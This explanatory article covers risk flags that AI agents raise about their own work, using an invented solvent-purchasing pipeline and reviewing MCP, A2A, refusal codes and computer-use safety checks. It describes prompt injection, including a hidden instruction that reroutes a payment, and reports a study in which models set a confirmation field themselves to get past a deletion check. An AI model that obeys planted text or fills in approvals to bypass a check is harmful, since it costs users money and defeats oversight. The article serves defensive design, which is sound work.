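# Machine-Readable Self-Reported Risk Flags in AI Agent Pipelines

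## What a self-reported risk flag is

A self-reported risk flag is a machine-readable field or message in which an AI model reports a problem with its own work. The flag may indicate low confidence in a result, possible hostile instructions in the input, or a risk that someone will be harmed. Another piece of software, either ordinary code or a second AI model, reads the flag. Such flags matter mostly in agent pipelines, where several models, tools and programs pass work to one another to finish a task, because a person may see nothing until the task is over. Designers have yet to settle whether models should emit these flags in one standard form and how the receiving software should respond.

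### How an agent pipeline works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, developers put it inside a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the model, carries out the actions it requests, routes its messages and enforces permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "open this web address". The harness executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model gets next. The model then outputs another tool call or a final answer. Because the model never accesses the web or a bank account directly, a check in the harness can stop an action whatever the model has written.

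Longer tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrator (usually a model in its own harness, sometimes a fixed program) divides the task, delegates the parts to subagents and decides what to do with the results. The delegation can be a tool call, as the programmer Willison (2025) found when he took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A handoff is the point at which one component's output becomes another's input. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a handoff from communication because the receiver executes or builds on what it gets.

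Such pipelines are less common than the talk about them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that, outside coding, few had deliberately connected their agents. Where firms did chain agents in customer-facing systems, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole original context. This design is fairly safe because any warning in the original context is passed on with it.

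### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or message so that a model reading it follows the planter's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that gives a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that orders the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Current models enforce no boundary between the recruiter's text and the candidate's; they predict the next token from all of it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and advises developers to limit what the surrounding system can do when an attack succeeds.

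*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the hostile text, from indirect injection, where the text is in material the agent retrieves. Pipelines are especially exposed to indirect injection because an agent that summarizes a page containing hostile text may pass that text to agents that never opened the page.

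### A purchase, done twice

The example from here on is an invented purchasing pipeline. A factory needs 40 drums of cleaning solvent. A reader subagent opens suppliers' web pages and extracts the terms, an analyst subagent compares the offers, an orchestrator chooses one, and a payment agent pays.

Each kind of flag has a natural place in it:

- **Uncertainty.** A price list is ambiguous between dollars per drum and dollars per pallet, and the reader has had to pick one.
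- **Suspected injection.** A page contains text that addresses automated buyers and tries to steer them.
- **Risk of harm.** The order is correct in every detail, but 40 more drums would exceed what the site can safely store. This kind also covers harm from something the model itself has done, such as paying an invoice twice.

Now suppose that an intruder has altered supplier C's page. C has the lowest price, 140 dollars a drum, and the page now carries a line of white text on a white background, instructing purchasing software to send the money to a new bank account. In one run, the reader hands over this record:

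```json
{
  "supplier": "C",
  "price_per_drum": 140,
  "pay_to": "account ending 7731",
  "risk_flag": {"kind": "suspected_injection", "about": "pay_to"}
}
```

The analyst copies the flag into its comparison, and the orchestrator picks C. The harness blocks payment on any offer with an open injection flag until a person clears the flag. Someone in the purchasing office phones C, gets the right account number, and the payment goes out a day late.

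In the other run, the reader puts the same suspicion in the last sentence of a paragraph, saying that the page had some odd text aimed at automated buyers, so the account details may be worth confirming. The analyst condenses the suppliers' paragraphs into a table with columns only for price, delivery, warranty and account, which leaves out the warning. The orchestrator picks the lowest price, and the payment agent sends 5,600 dollars to the intruder.

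Shi and colleagues call this sort of failure confidence laundering, in which a handoff makes an uncertain decision look certain. It can happen without an attacker. An analyst that leaned 51 to 49 towards C outputs "C", and so does one that leaned 99 to 1, so the orchestrator cannot distinguish between them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to a firm's finances and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker gets in through a minor tool and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The agencies recommend that agents by default stop and escalate to human reviewers "in uncertain scenarios". Software can follow that advice only if something marks the scenario as uncertain.

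### Why a code and not a caveat

Web programmers faced a version of this problem long before agents. *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023), an internet standard for error messages, also uses a purchase as its example. A shop's server refuses an order, and its reply contains a code for the problem type (out of credit), a separate number for the balance (30), and a sentence for humans explaining that the balance is 30 and the item costs 50. Under the standard, programs should identify the problem by its code and not parse the sentence for information. The server might later reword the sentence or send it in another language, and a program searching for "not enough credit" would then find nothing.

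A language model's caveats are even harder to search for, because "may be worth confirming", "I'd double-check this" and "assuming the page is accurate" could all express the same doubt. The word "uncertain" might also describe the solvent market rather than the model's own doubt.

A flag needs its own field even though the receiver is often a language model, which can read prose well. The analyst would have kept the sentence in some runs but might have dropped it in others. The rule that blocked the payment was a few lines of ordinary code in the harness, and that code needs a field to test. Reid and colleagues list free-text handoffs among the conditions that make failures more likely, and fixed schemas among the controls, because a schema lets software validate and log what passes between agents.

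A coded field is easier to find than a caveat, but it is no more likely to be true. Shi and colleagues warn that a tidy structured field can look validated when nobody has validated it. A code also works only if the sender and receiver share the same definitions. Under the error-message standard, programs must ignore any additional field they do not recognise, so a flag invented by one developer would have no effect in another developer's software. This limitation has led to interest in a shared vocabulary. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), for instance, proposes using an existing international standard, PSUM, to describe each uncertainty together with the upstream doubts it depends on and the downstream ones it causes.

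### Self-reports, outside monitors and declared hints

A pipeline can get risk information from the model doing the work or from other sources, and the two are easy to confuse because both may appear as warnings in the same log.

A self-report comes from the model whose run it describes, so it can include information that the output leaves out. For example, a model that had to choose between "per drum" and "per pallet" can report both options, while its finished record shows only the one it chose. But whatever misled the model may also have corrupted the report.

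An outside classifier or monitor is separate software that inspects the run. Anthropic describes two in auto mode, a setting that lets its agent take most actions without asking for approval. A probe scans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to the agent's input when a result looks like an attempt to hijack it. A second model then judges each action before it executes. Neither is a self-report, even though the probe's warning appears in the agent's context. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also mentions classifiers that read a model's internal activations and so do not depend on what it outputs.

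A tool's author can also declare risks in advance. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the author can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These marks are hints that are not guaranteed to be accurate, and the receiving software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. They also describe the tool rather than a particular use of it, so the factory's payment tool would carry the same "destructive" mark whether it was paying a routine invoice or sending money to the intruder's account.

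"Risk flag" will mean the self-report only.

### Misses, false alarms and confidence scores

A flag can fail by not being raised when there is a real problem (a miss) or by being raised when there is none (a false alarm). Suppose the reader opens 1,000 supplier pages, of which 20 contain an injection. It flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 clean pages, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Only 16 of its 65 flags are correct, about one in four, because clean pages are so much more common.

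Whether one in four is good enough depends on costs. If a phone call to the supplier takes 20 dollars' worth of someone's time and a stolen payment loses 5,600 dollars, the 49 wasted calls cost 980 dollars, far less than one stolen payment. The calculation changes if the person stops making the calls. Reid and colleagues call it consent fatigue when reviewers end up rubber-stamping repeated requests.

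Uncertainty flags often carry a number, and there are two different things to ask of it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p,$$

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the answer was right. Of all the comparisons on which the analyst states 80%, 80% should turn out correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates the cases that go right from those that go wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half), so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

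For example, the analyst makes five comparisons and gets three right, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The two wrong answers have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. To turn these confidences into flags, someone has to pick a threshold. Flagging everything below 0.75 catches both errors but adds one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 removes the false alarm but misses one of the errors.

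Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a confidence score can easily have one without the other. An analyst that is right on 80 comparisons out of 100 and attaches "80%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for telling which answers to check. Lin and colleagues make this point about constant guesses in general. An analyst with the same record that attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though every answer it marks "98%" is wrong.

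Researchers often summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The 99-and-98 analyst scores 20.4 percentage points if its two confidence values get separate bins and 18.8 if they share one, so the result depends partly on how the researcher draws the bins. The Brier score needs no bins and penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The constant analyst scores 0.16 and the other scores 0.19.

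Which property matters more depends on the receiver. A harness that holds the least certain tenth of orders for review needs only a good ranking. A harness that weighs the 20-dollar call against the 5,600-dollar loss should call whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 0.4%, so it needs accurate probabilities.

### What a flag needs in order to help

To be useful, a flag must be accurate, survive every handoff between the emitter and whatever can act on it, and change what the receiver does. It is accurate if the emitter raises it when there is reason to and otherwise leaves it down. A warning has no effect if the orchestrator reads it and pays anyway. Losses at these points add up. Suppose the reader flags 16 of the 20 poisoned pages, the analyst's table keeps 12 of those flags, and the orchestrator holds payment on 9. Then 11 of the 20 bad offers can still go through, even though the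 reader caught 80% of them.

A flag must also be hard to forge, because it is a message between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list altered, replayed and spoofed messages between agents among the risks of AI agent systems. An intruder who can forge flags could mark C's offer as already cleared, or raise false warnings against every supplier except C.

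## Status signals in today's tool and agent protocols

The `risk_flag` field in the purchasing example is invented. Developers who want a real subagent to send such a flag have to fit it into the fields that existing protocols define. The designers of those protocols mostly had other problems in mind, such as a tool that crashes or a task that needs a password.

### Tool errors and tool hints in MCP

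In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client inside the harness sends each tool call to a server, the program that offers the tool. The server returns a result, which can include a true-or-false field called `isError`. The server's code sets this field to true when the tool runs into a problem, such as a supplier's website timing out. If the field is missing, the client assumes false. The details go into the ordinary text of the result, and the client should pass them to the model so that the model can correct its request or try something else. A call to a nonexistent tool produces a numbered protocol error instead.

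An attack doesn't have to cause an error. Supplier C's page loads normally, so the browsing tool returns it, including the white text, with `isError` unset. A developer could wrap the reader subagent as an MCP tool and have the wrapper set `isError` whenever the reader flags a possible injection. But the orchestrator would then get the same value for a poisoned page as for one that timed out. Programs often retry after an error, and a retry would fetch the poisoned page again.

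A tool's author can also declare four hints in the tool's definition, including the read-only and destructive marks mentioned earlier. The Model Context Protocol blog gives an example of what a client might do with each:

| Hint | Default | Meaning when true | Possible client behaviour when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool changes nothing | Skip the confirmation prompt |
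| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool's changes may destroy something | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating the same call is safe | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool deals with outside systems or content | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in outside content. A strict client would therefore ask for confirmation before both an unlabelled price lookup and an unlabelled payment. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, although as of early 2026 none displayed them in the confirmation prompt.

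Of the four, `openWorldHint` is the closest to an injection warning, but the browsing tool would have the same value for every page it opened. In the earlier example of 1,000 supplier pages, it would raise a false alarm on every clean page. It is more useful for marking when outside content enters a session, after which the client can apply stricter rules.

Contributors have proposed further labels, including some for trust and sensitivity. The newest Model Context Protocol specification is dated 28 July 2026. The main changes listed on the protocol's blog concern connections, authorization and extensions, and none adds a field for confidence or risk.

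### Task states in A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that may come from different companies. A client agent sends a task to a remote agent, and the remote agent's server reports the state of the task as the work goes on. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in its version 0.2.1, lists nine states. Five of them track ordinary progress or bookkeeping: `submitted`, `working`, `completed`, `canceled` and `unknown`. The other four indicate that something is in the way:

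- **`input-required`:** The agent needs more information. The task pauses until the client sends it.
- **`auth-required`:** The agent needs credentials, such as a login for a supplier's portal. The accompanying message should explain which ones. The client obtains them outside the protocol, and the task pauses in the meantime.
- **`rejected`:** The agent declines the task, which ends it. Google Cloud notes that this can happen at the start or later, once an agent has determined that it "can't or won't proceed".
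- **`failed`:** An error ended the task.

Version 1.0 of the protocol renamed the states. For example, `input-required` became `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists `rejected` and `auth-required` as additions in its summary of the changes, but version 0.2.1 already had both.

Suppose that the reader is an A2A agent and cannot tell whether a price is per drum or per pallet. It could pause and report this status, shown here in shortened form with the newer names:

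```json
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "parts": [{"text": "Is supplier C's price per drum or per pallet?"}]
  }
}
```

The orchestrator's software can respond to the state without interpreting any prose, because the state means that the task has paused and needs an answer. But the reason for the pause appears only in the message, which is optional and has no fixed format. The reader agent would report the same state whether it lacked a delivery address or had found suspicious text on the page. A message can also contain structured data, so two teams that agreed on a format could put the whole `risk_flag` record there, but an orchestrator from another company would not be programmed to look for it.

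A2A is also awkward for an agent that finishes its work with doubts, because the protocol has no state for "completed, but check the price". The agent must either pause a task it could have completed or report `completed` and put the doubt in the text. It also cannot reopen the task if it discovers a problem later. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* classes `completed`, `failed`, `canceled` and `rejected` as terminal, and a client that tries to subscribe to updates on a task in one of those states gets an error. A payment agent that found out the next day that it had paid an invoice twice would have to report the mistake some other way.

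It is also hard to tell whose judgement a state reflects. Google designed A2A for "potentially opaque" agents, which do not have to reveal their internal reasoning or tools. A remote agent may report `rejected` because its model objected to the task, or because ordinary code blocked an order above a spending limit. Only the model's objection would be a self-report, but the client sees the same state in both cases.

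### Refusals and stop reasons

Model providers attach a code to each response to explain why the model stopped generating. Most of these codes are routine and mean that the model finished, reached the length limit or requested a tool call. A few concern safety, and who sets them varies from code to code.

In 2025, Anthropic added the value `refusal` to its `stop_reason` field for cases where a classifier running alongside the model cuts off a response. The developer should remove or rewrite the offending turn before continuing the conversation. Google's Gemini API has a similar value, `SAFETY`, for content that its filters stop, so both values indicate decisions made outside the model.

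OpenAI has a `content_filter` value for the same purpose, but it also has a separate `refusal` field that holds the model's own words when it declines a request. OpenAI added the field in 2024 with Structured Outputs, a mode that makes the model answer in a format the developer chooses. A refusal would not fit that format, and a program written to read a price and an account number might misread it. The program can instead detect a refusal by checking whether the field is empty. The field gives the model's self-report a standard place, although the explanation inside it is still prose.

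A refusal can't substitute for a risk flag, because it replaces the answer. If the reader refuses to process supplier C's page, the orchestrator loses the cheapest offer, whereas a flag would let it keep the price and treat only the account number as suspect. Models can also decline in ordinary sentences, in which case the API reports a normal finish.

A receiver cannot always tell from the task why an agent stopped. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to certain cybersecurity and biology requests, and recent account activity can affect whether a user sees a message such as "This content can't be shown". A subagent might therefore be stopped partly because of what other agents on the same account did.

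The status `completed` is easy to misread. OpenAI explains that in its interface, this status on a tool call means the model has finished writing the call. The harness still has to execute it.

### OpenAI's computer-use safety checks

The closest existing design to the flag in the purchasing example comes from computer use, in which a model operates a browser or desktop. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI's service sometimes attaches a list called `pending_safety_checks` to the action.

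White text on a white background would not show up in a screenshot, so suppose that the intruder has put the new payment instructions in a visible banner on supplier C's page. The harness might then receive something like this, again shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "computer_call",
  "pending_safety_checks": [{
    "id": "check_01",
    "code": "malicious_instructions",
    "message": "We've detected instructions that may cause..."
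  }],
  "action": {"type": "click", "x": 412, "y": 560}
}
```

Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud, describes three codes:

- **`malicious_instructions`:** The screenshot contains hostile content that might change the model's behaviour.
- **`irrelevant_domain`:** The current web address seems unrelated to the conversation so far.
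- **`sensitive_domain`:** The current web address belongs to a sensitive site.

The last two checks require the harness to send the current address, which is optional. Without it, only the screenshot check runs. In OpenAI's Java library, *Class ResponseComputerToolCall.PendingSafetyCheck* always has an id, but the code and message are optional, so a harness that sorts checks by code needs a rule for those without one.

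Microsoft tells developers to hand control to a person whenever a check appears. For the first two codes, the person should review the model's actions and confirm that it is behaving as intended. On a sensitive site, the person should actively watch the model work, and Microsoft suggests that the application could measure whether they are paying attention. To continue, the harness copies the checks into the `acknowledged_safety_checks` field of its next request.

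Unlike a free-text caveat, this design includes a code that lets software distinguish a suspected attack from a visit to a bank's website, and an id that ties each acknowledgement to a particular warning. The conversation also can't continue until the harness has responded. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a request failed with error 400 because one check had no acknowledgement.

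### Who raises the check

The documentation is inconsistent about which component raises a safety check. Microsoft writes that "the system" evaluates the screenshot and the address, then that "the model raises a safety check" with its next action, and later that "the service" detected the risk. OpenAI calls them "API safety checks" in one current guide, but in another it describes a sample that stops "if the model requests a safety check".

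Separate software in OpenAI's service most likely detects the problem and attaches the warning to the model's output. Two of the three checks examine a web address that the harness supplies, which requires no report from the model. The message's wording ("We've detected") also sounds more like a service addressing a developer than a model describing its own run. Microsoft describes the older computer-use model itself as designed to "identify and ignore" injections on websites. A model that silently ignores an injection may protect its own run, but it leaves no warning for the other agents in the pipeline.

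So the check is an outside monitor's warning, as defined earlier, even though it arrives in the same record as the model's action. A self-report could use the same format, but the check's accuracy would not measure how well models report on themselves.

OpenAI recommends that the model report its own suspicions in plain text. Under its suggested instructions, a model that sees what appears to be an injection on a page should stop, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed. The model then returns an ordinary message and takes no further action. In OpenAI's sample code, a final message without a tool call ends the loop and the program prints the text, so a warning about supplier C's page would end the run in the same way as a report that the order had gone through. OpenAI advises developers to inspect the remaining output for an answer or a request for help, but a person or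 another model has to read the text to tell which it is.

### Acknowledgement without a human

An acknowledgement shows only that the harness sent the check back. Steel, a company that rents out cloud browsers, publishes a set of starter programs called *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*. The programs come in four languages, and all of them acknowledge every check automatically by default. The Go version prints a line for each check and continues. Steel advises developers to turn this setting off in production and get a person's approval for each check. If a developer copies the starter code and keeps the default, the harness can receive a warning from the service and the pipeline will continue regardless.

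Developers have understandable reasons to want this. The user on the OpenAI forum was automating a Windows desktop and kept getting the error, usually when the model had to click an icon, and asked how to prevent the error or make the model ignore it and continue.

The order of events weakens the check further. The format does not enforce Steel's claim that an action "won't take effect" until the harness acknowledges the checks. The harness, not OpenAI's service, clicks in the browser, and it sends the acknowledgement in the same message as the screenshot taken after the click. If the harness clicks "Pay" before asking a person, the service can refuse to continue the conversation, but the payment has already gone through. The check protects the factory only if the harness holds the action until a person approves it.

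OpenAI's current sample has a safer default, since a pending check stops the run unless the developer has added a step for human approval. The checks have also carried over from the tool that Microsoft's guide describes to the newer `computer` tool, where both OpenAI's sample and two of Steel's programs handle them. OpenAI announced that the older model, `computer-use-preview`, would shut down on 23 July 2026.

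OpenAI used to recommend the `computer` tool first, but for GPT-6 Astra it recommends letting the model write short scripts that operate the browser, with the tool as an alternative. A script arrives as an ordinary function call, and OpenAI's sample loop for scripts has no step for pending checks. Its example harness has a person approve every script, which OpenAI calls a conservative demonstration. In real deployments, developers have to build rules for particular actions into the software that runs the scripts.

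### Google's version

Google's *Computer use* guide describes a mechanism similar to OpenAI's check, which has a code for the reason and leaves the response to the developer. In Google's version, a proposed action can include a `safety_decision`, which classifies the action as allowed, in need of confirmation or blocked, and the reason is given in free text. A harness can therefore read what to do from the field, but has to interpret prose to find out why.

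The decision appears among the arguments of the model's function call, next to the click coordinates, so it looks like the model wrote it. Google attributes it to "an internal safety system", which works from policy categories such as financial transactions, account creation and legal agreements. Developers can switch some of these categories off. A separate feature, off by default, detects injections in screenshots and blocks the action when it finds one.

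After a person confirms, the harness sets `safety_acknowledgement` to true in the result it returns. Google's sample confirmation function is a placeholder for a real prompt that prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". If a developer pasted it unchanged, it would approve everything, much as Steel's programs do.

In the same guide, Google defines an example custom tool, `yield_to_user`, which is simpler and closer to a self-reported flag. The model can call it when an action is "unsafe or ambiguous", and must include a reason. The report comes from the model itself, and ordinary code can recognise the report by the tool's name, without searching any prose. If the reader had this tool, the harness could pause the purchase as soon as the model called it. But one tool covers both uncertainty and danger, the reason is free text, and each developer has to define the tool.

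### What each protocol can express

The table shows where each kind of flag would fit. The two computer-use rows cover only the check or decision that the service attaches, since the model can always put a warning in its ordinary output. None of these protocols has a code for a model to report harm it has already done, such as paying an invoice twice.

| Protocol or interface | Uncertainty | Suspected injection | Risk of harm |
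|---|---|---|---|
| MCP results and hints | Free text only | Free text only; `openWorldHint` describes the tool, not the page | Free text only; `destructiveHint` describes the tool, not the call |
| A2A task states | Standard field if the agent pauses to ask (`input-required`); otherwise free text | Free text only | Standard field if the agent declines the task (`rejected`), with the reason in free text |
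| Refusal markers and stop reasons | Free text only | Free text only | Standard field if the response stops; free text if the work continues |
| OpenAI computer-use checks | Not at all | Standard field (`malicious_instructions`), raised by the service | Standard field for sensitive sites; not at all for other harms |
| Google computer-use decisions | Not at all | The service blocks the action if the developer has turned detection on | Standard field for the decision, with the reason in free text; raised by the service |

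## What a standard flag would need to say

The reader's flag in the purchasing example has two fields, `kind` and `about`. They are enough when one company writes both the reader and the harness, because its programmers can settle everything else in advance. Software from another maker would need more information to decide what to do. A fuller flag might look like this, which is an illustration and not an existing standard:

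```json
{
  "id": "flag-0317",
  "kind": "suspected_injection",
  "probability": 0.9,
  "severity": "high",
  "about": "offers.C.pay_to",
  "evidence": "saved-page-0412, line 88",
  "request": "hold_payment",
  "emitter": "reader-2",
  "raised_at": "2026-12-03T09:14:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:00Z"
}
```

Some decision goes wrong if a field is missing:

- **`id`:** A person needs it to clear this flag without clearing others, as with OpenAI's safety checks.
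- **`kind`:** The harness needs it to choose a response. A doubtful price calls for another look at the price list, while an oversized order calls for a word with whoever runs the solvent store. Without the kind, the harness has to treat both alike.
- **`probability` and `severity`:** Together they show whether a problem is worth someone's time. A 5% chance of losing 5,600 dollars justifies a 20-dollar phone call, but a 5% chance of a 100-dollar surcharge does not. A harness with only the probability could not tell these cases apart.
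- **`about`:** Without it, the harness must either block supplier C's whole offer or let all of it through.
- **`evidence`:** A person needs to see what the reader saw before clearing the flag. The field should point to a saved copy, since the supplier may have repaired the live page. It should not quote the hostile text, because every model that read the flag would then read the instruction too.
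- **`request`:** The orchestrator needs to know whether the reader has stopped and is waiting for an answer, or has finished and only wants a payment held. The request is advice, and the harness's own rules decide.
- **`emitter`:** The receiver can weigh the flag by that agent's record, and can see that the analyst's copy of the reader's warning is not a second opinion. A name proves little without a signature.
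- **`raised_at`:** If the reader opens the page twice and flags it once, the harness has to know which visit came later.
- **`expires_at`:** Without it, one bad afternoon could keep supplier C off the list for years. An expired flag should prompt a fresh look at the page and should not count as an all-clear.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has precedents for two of these fields. According to its *Key Changes* (2026), servers should now identify themselves in every result and must state how long clients may reuse certain results, such as a list of tools.

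### One number or several causes

Combining most of these fields into a single risk score would hide the reason for the warning from the receiver. *AgentTrust* (2026) instead prompts an outside model to judge an agent's actions and return separate ratings for data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep and reversibility, along with an overall risk level, a verdict and a confidence score. A harness could use these ratings to let a risky but reversible action proceed and hold an irreversible one.

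Even this detailed format is ambiguous, because the prompt requires a confidence between 0 and 1 but does not define it. If it means confidence in the verdict, 0.9 beside "allow" and 0.9 beside "block" indicate opposite levels of danger. A standard would have to define its probability as the chance that the reported problem is real.

The right number also depends on the decision. In *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that an agent's confidence helps a reviewer judge whether its recommendation is correct. AWS argues that it helps less when the reviewer must approve a risky action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it thought was wrong. AWS recommends independent checks for those approvals instead.

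That argument is strongest for a single agent. In the factory's pipeline, the reader that found the account number may flag it as uncertain when the payment agent does not. The reader's flag is still a self-report, but it comes from an agent that did not propose the payment, so it can give the gate information that the payment agent's flag would not.

### What silence means

If supplier B's record is handed over without a flag, the reader may have checked it for an injection and found none, the reader may never have checked, or the reader's developer may never have heard of risk flags.

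MCP's optional tool hints show how common that last explanation can be. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, and 195 ran. Of the 194 that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A missing hint in this sample therefore reflected a choice about the whole server and gave no information about the particular tool.

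MCP's rule is to assume the worst about a tool without hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of following that rule. They read the source code of 41 open-source hosts (applications that run a model and toolkits for building them) and paired each host with a sample of destructive tools. In 74.9% of pairs, the tool would run by default with no enforced human approval. If every host prompted users before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%, or to at least 10.6% counting destructive tools that the automated search missed. But users would also face a prompt in 82.4% of pairs where the tool looked destructive but was not, up from 19.9%.

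If emitters send a flag only when something is wrong, a missing flag could mean either that the emitter found no problem or that it never checked. The harness will interrupt people constantly if it treats every missing flag as a danger, and will accept unchecked work if it doesn't. A required field could separate the cases with values such as "nothing found" and "not checked".

In July 2026, MCP added a required `resultType` field to every result. Its value is either `complete` or `input_required`, and clients must read a missing value from an older server as `complete`. The same default would be dangerous for a risk flag, because an older emitter that omitted the flag might never have checked for risks. The harness should treat a missing flag as "unknown" and could then decide how to proceed based on the stakes, for example by letting a price lookup continue but checking a payment.

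A "nothing found" result doesn't prove that a page is safe either. In the earlier example of 1,000 supplier pages, 2% of all pages were poisoned, compared with 4 of the 935 unflagged pages, or about 0.4%. Phoning the supplier stops being worthwhile at roughly that rate.

### Fixed declarations and run-time values

MCP's hints are fixed when a tool is defined, so they have to cover the worst case. *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a file tool that can both read and delete, which must be marked destructive even when an agent only uses it to read. Morrow proposes that the client send the intended arguments to the server before the call and get back hints for that use. The factory's payment tool could then return a milder label for a routine invoice than for a payment to a new account.

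That would still be the server's assessment, made before the call. The reader cannot detect that a page is poisoned until it opens the page, so a risk flag has to be set at run time. A fixed declaration could still support it. If the reader declared in advance that it checks for injections but has no information about storage limits, the harness could tell that a missing flag suggests the reader found no injection, but shows nothing about storage.

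### Five questions for a new label

In March 2026, contributors to the Model Context Protocol blog proposed five tentative questions for judging new tool annotations, which are labels on tools. The questions also work for flags that a model raises.

*What client behaviour does it enable?* The contributors would leave out any label that doesn't change what a client does. An injection flag easily meets this test, because the harness can hold the payment and require approval for the pipeline's next action. A harm flag can stop an order that would overfill the store, or start a refund for an invoice paid twice. An uncertainty flag meets the test only if it identifies the doubtful item. If the reader reports 70% confidence in a whole page, the harness can do little except ask someone to read the page.

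A flag that removes a check needs much more trust than one that adds a check. A client uses a read-only hint to skip a confirmation, so the hint is useful only if the client believes it. A false display title does little damage. A flag that adds a check can be useful even from an unreliable emitter, since an unnecessary uncertainty flag leads only to another look at the price list, and a false injection or harm flag to a phone call or a late order. A report of "no injection found" is especially weak, because an injection that has taken over the reader can also control what it reports.

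A custom field might work instead of a standard flag. MCP messages have a slot called `_meta` where developers can put their own fields, and GitHub has tried using it to label tool results. The *ifc* package documentation (pkg.go.dev, 2026) defines the labels as trusted or untrusted and public or private, and leaves enforcement to a separate service. A code change by gokhanarkan for GitHub's server always labels issue search results as untrusted, because users write the issues, and sends the label only in an opt-in mode.

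The factory runs both ends of its pipeline, so private fields would be enough for all three kinds of flag. Across companies, injection flags are the best candidates for a standard field, because a suspicion of hostile text means much the same everywhere. A storage limit is specific to one site, and a confidence of 0.8 means little to a receiver that does not know how well the emitter is calibrated.

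*Does it help reason about combinations?* The blog's example is an agent that has private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, which together make theft possible. An injection flag helps because it marks when hostile content enters a pipeline that can also make payments. An uncertainty flag helps if later agents can trace which decisions depend on the doubtful price. A harm flag can easily miss a combination. Two orders might each fit in the solvent store but overfill it together, and an agent that saw only one order would have no reason to flag it.

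*Is it a hint or a contract?* A hint informs a decision, and a contract guarantees something. All three kinds of flag are hints, because the model can be wrong. The harness can enforce its rule that holds flagged payments, but the rule works only when a flag arrives. If the factory needs a guarantee that it will never exceed its storage limit, ordinary code should add up the drums before every order.

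### The case for and against a shared vocabulary

With a standard, tools and agents from different makers could act on one another's warnings. Shared codes would also let a buyer compare how often two suppliers' agents miss the same kind of problem. Demand is uneven, however. According to the blog, companies adopting MCP want more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox.

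A standard field can also go unused. Yao and colleagues found that a destructive hint changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts, because 7 already prompted before ordinary calls and 32 had no approval step by default. According to MCP's November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), most implementers have also not adopted the protocol's labels for the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers are considering whether to deprecate them.

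Models may also fill in the field by habit, or to get past a check. Yao and colleagues built a server whose delete tool ran only if the call included `confirm=true`, which the model could set itself. They then gave five low-cost models text containing a planted instruction to delete a note of tax records. Even when the planted text did not mention the confirmation field, 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded because the models supplied the value themselves. A payment agent that had to report "nothing found" before paying might learn to supply that answer just as readily.

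Labels can give false assurance too. The 5.4% of pairs that would remain unapproved under the stricter rule involve destructive tools that their developers marked as read-only or non-destructive. Developers may also assume someone else is acting on the labels. Yao and colleagues mention a server whose confirmation step is off by default because its developer expects clients to guard against destructive calls, but most hosts in the study don't.

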